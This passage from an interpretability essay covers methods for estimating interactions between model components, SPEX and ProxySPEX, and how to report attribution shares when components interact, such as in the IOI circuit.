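Running more tests of single components doesn't help. *Mechanistic Tomography (2026)* makes this point about statistical methods that recover many effects from relatively few measurements. If the fitted model has no interaction terms, more measurements only make the wrong model more precise. Representing two-component interactions requires at least adding a term for each pair. This may also require a different set of tests, because one that is adequate for estimating single effects may not be adequate for pairs.

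### Looking for the few large interactions

Some recent methods avoid testing every combination by assuming that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for explaining how the words in a prompt combine. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the two words are positive only in combination. SPEX can find such combinations among about 1,000 words or other features, whereas methods that list every combination are limited to about 20.

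SPEX represents the output as a sum with one term for each set of features. Each term adds a fixed amount, the set's Fourier coefficient, if an even number of the set's features are off, and subtracts it if the number is odd. With only two mechanisms, the pair's coefficient is I/4. With more, it is a quarter of the average of the pair's I over all on/off combinations of the other mechanisms.

The method makes two assumptions: that most coefficients are close to zero (sparsity), and that the large ones involve only a few features, usually fewer than five. It then works as follows:

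1. Run the model on a set of on/off patterns chosen so that the results add the coefficients together in groups.
2. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. Repeat the runs with shifted patterns, which flip the sign of that coefficient in a way that identifies its set of features.
3. Use the coefficients found so far to update the remaining groups, and repeat until no more appear.

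The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. With 100 features there are about 79 million sets of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs, though that is still a lot of computation for a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by roughly a factor of ten by adding a third assumption, hierarchy. If an interaction among three features is large, some of the smaller sets within it should have large coefficients too. The paper tests this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the sets with the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subsets with one feature fewer also had large coefficients.

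ProxySPEX runs the language model on random on/off patterns and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again. In two of the tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

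The hierarchy assumption is reasonable for AND and OR relations, where each mechanism has an effect when averaged over the states of the others. It fails when the state of one mechanism completely reverses the effect of another. Suppose the output is 4 when A and B are both on or both off, and 0 otherwise. The interaction term is 8, but each mechanism's average effect is zero, so a tree that tests one mechanism at a time gets no benefit from its first split. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did worse on functions with a few large interactions and no smaller ones beneath them.

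### What the method found for attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of three layers, from the beginning, middle and end of the network, each with 96 heads. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 questions. This took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. At that speed, testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take about ten days.

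They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep in a pruned model. On the remaining 111 questions, these models were consistently more accurate than models pruned using a purely additive fit or the best of 5,000 random sets of heads. This is good evidence that the interactions contain useful information. Interactions, especially those within the same layer, also made up more of the fitted variation in the last layers than in the first.

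This doesn't show that the method can already supply the interaction terms for a report. The random patterns switched off about half of the 96 heads each time, so the estimates describe a heavily damaged network and may be a poor guide to the effect of removing one head from an intact one. The output was measured as accuracy, which can create interactions between mechanisms that are additive in logits. The researchers also scaled up the combined output of the remaining heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones. Removing one head therefore amplified the others in its layer, which could produce interactions within layers, though it doesn't obviously explain why those interactions were larger in later layers.

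The saving also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Testing every pair among 96 heads in an otherwise intact network would take 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than the 5,000 random patterns. The random patterns are worth using because they also give information about larger sets and about how pairs behave when other heads are off.

A sensible way to use such methods is to find candidate interactions and then check them directly. If ProxySPEX identifies two heads or groups as interacting strongly, measuring their four outputs takes at most four more runs per prompt. The paper can report those outputs, along with how well the fitted model predicts combinations it was not trained on. If it predicts them poorly, a missing interaction in the fitted model is not evidence that the network lacks one.

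### When one percentage is enough

A paper should give a single percentage only if the range from the added share to the removal share is narrower than the precision that the decision needs. For two mechanisms, the width of this range is the size of I divided by the size of the total effect. For the name movers and their backups, for example, I is −0.72 and the total effect is 1.30, so the width is 55 points. The width varies greatly among the cases measured so far:

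| Mechanisms | Width of the range |
|---|---|
| Two routes for using the year, in three models | 5 points or less |
| The same routes in the DeepSeek model | 7 points |
| Name movers and their backups | 55 points |
| IOI circuit and the other heads | 68 points |

Someone deciding which of the two routes to study first could reasonably use a single percentage in all four models, provided that the routes' shares differ by much more than 7 points. For the name movers and the IOI circuit, a single percentage would be useless for almost any decision that depends on its value. The range is still enough for a decision that depends only on whether the circuit's share is above 50%, because both ends of the range are above 50%.

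The range should include the sampling margins at both ends. With more than two mechanisms, it should also cover every state of the others that the researcher can test, because the added and removal effects can agree while the effects in the states between them differ, as they do for L11H2. With seven groups of heads, there are 64 such states for each group. The range should be narrow within each important class of inputs and on the output scale that matters for the decision. Rescaling the output until the interaction disappears would satisfy the rule, but the result would be useful only to someone who cares about the rescaled output.

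### Readers who want one number

Many readers will still reasonably want one number. A table of conditional effects takes longer to understand than a percentage, and few people will remember it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than separate scores. Anyone comparing hundreds of components also needs a way to rank them.

A reader who wants one number usually has one question, and that question often has a definite answer. For example, deleting the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and the circuit heads contribute 2.24 when the other heads are off. Either figure can go in the title or abstract as long as its condition is stated too. Reporting it in logits rather than as a percentage avoids suggesting that the other heads must account for the remainder.

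For a ranking, researchers can choose the effect that matches its purpose, such as the removal effect for finding single points of failure. If they have no particular state in mind and need scores that sum to the total, they can use the Shapley value, as long as they call it a convention. For two mechanisms, they can also report the interaction term, one extra number that lets readers recover both effects. "The circuit's Shapley share is 95%, with an interaction equal to 68% of the total" is only slightly longer than "the circuit accounts for 95%", and readers are less likely to conclude from it that removing the other heads would reduce the total by only 5%.
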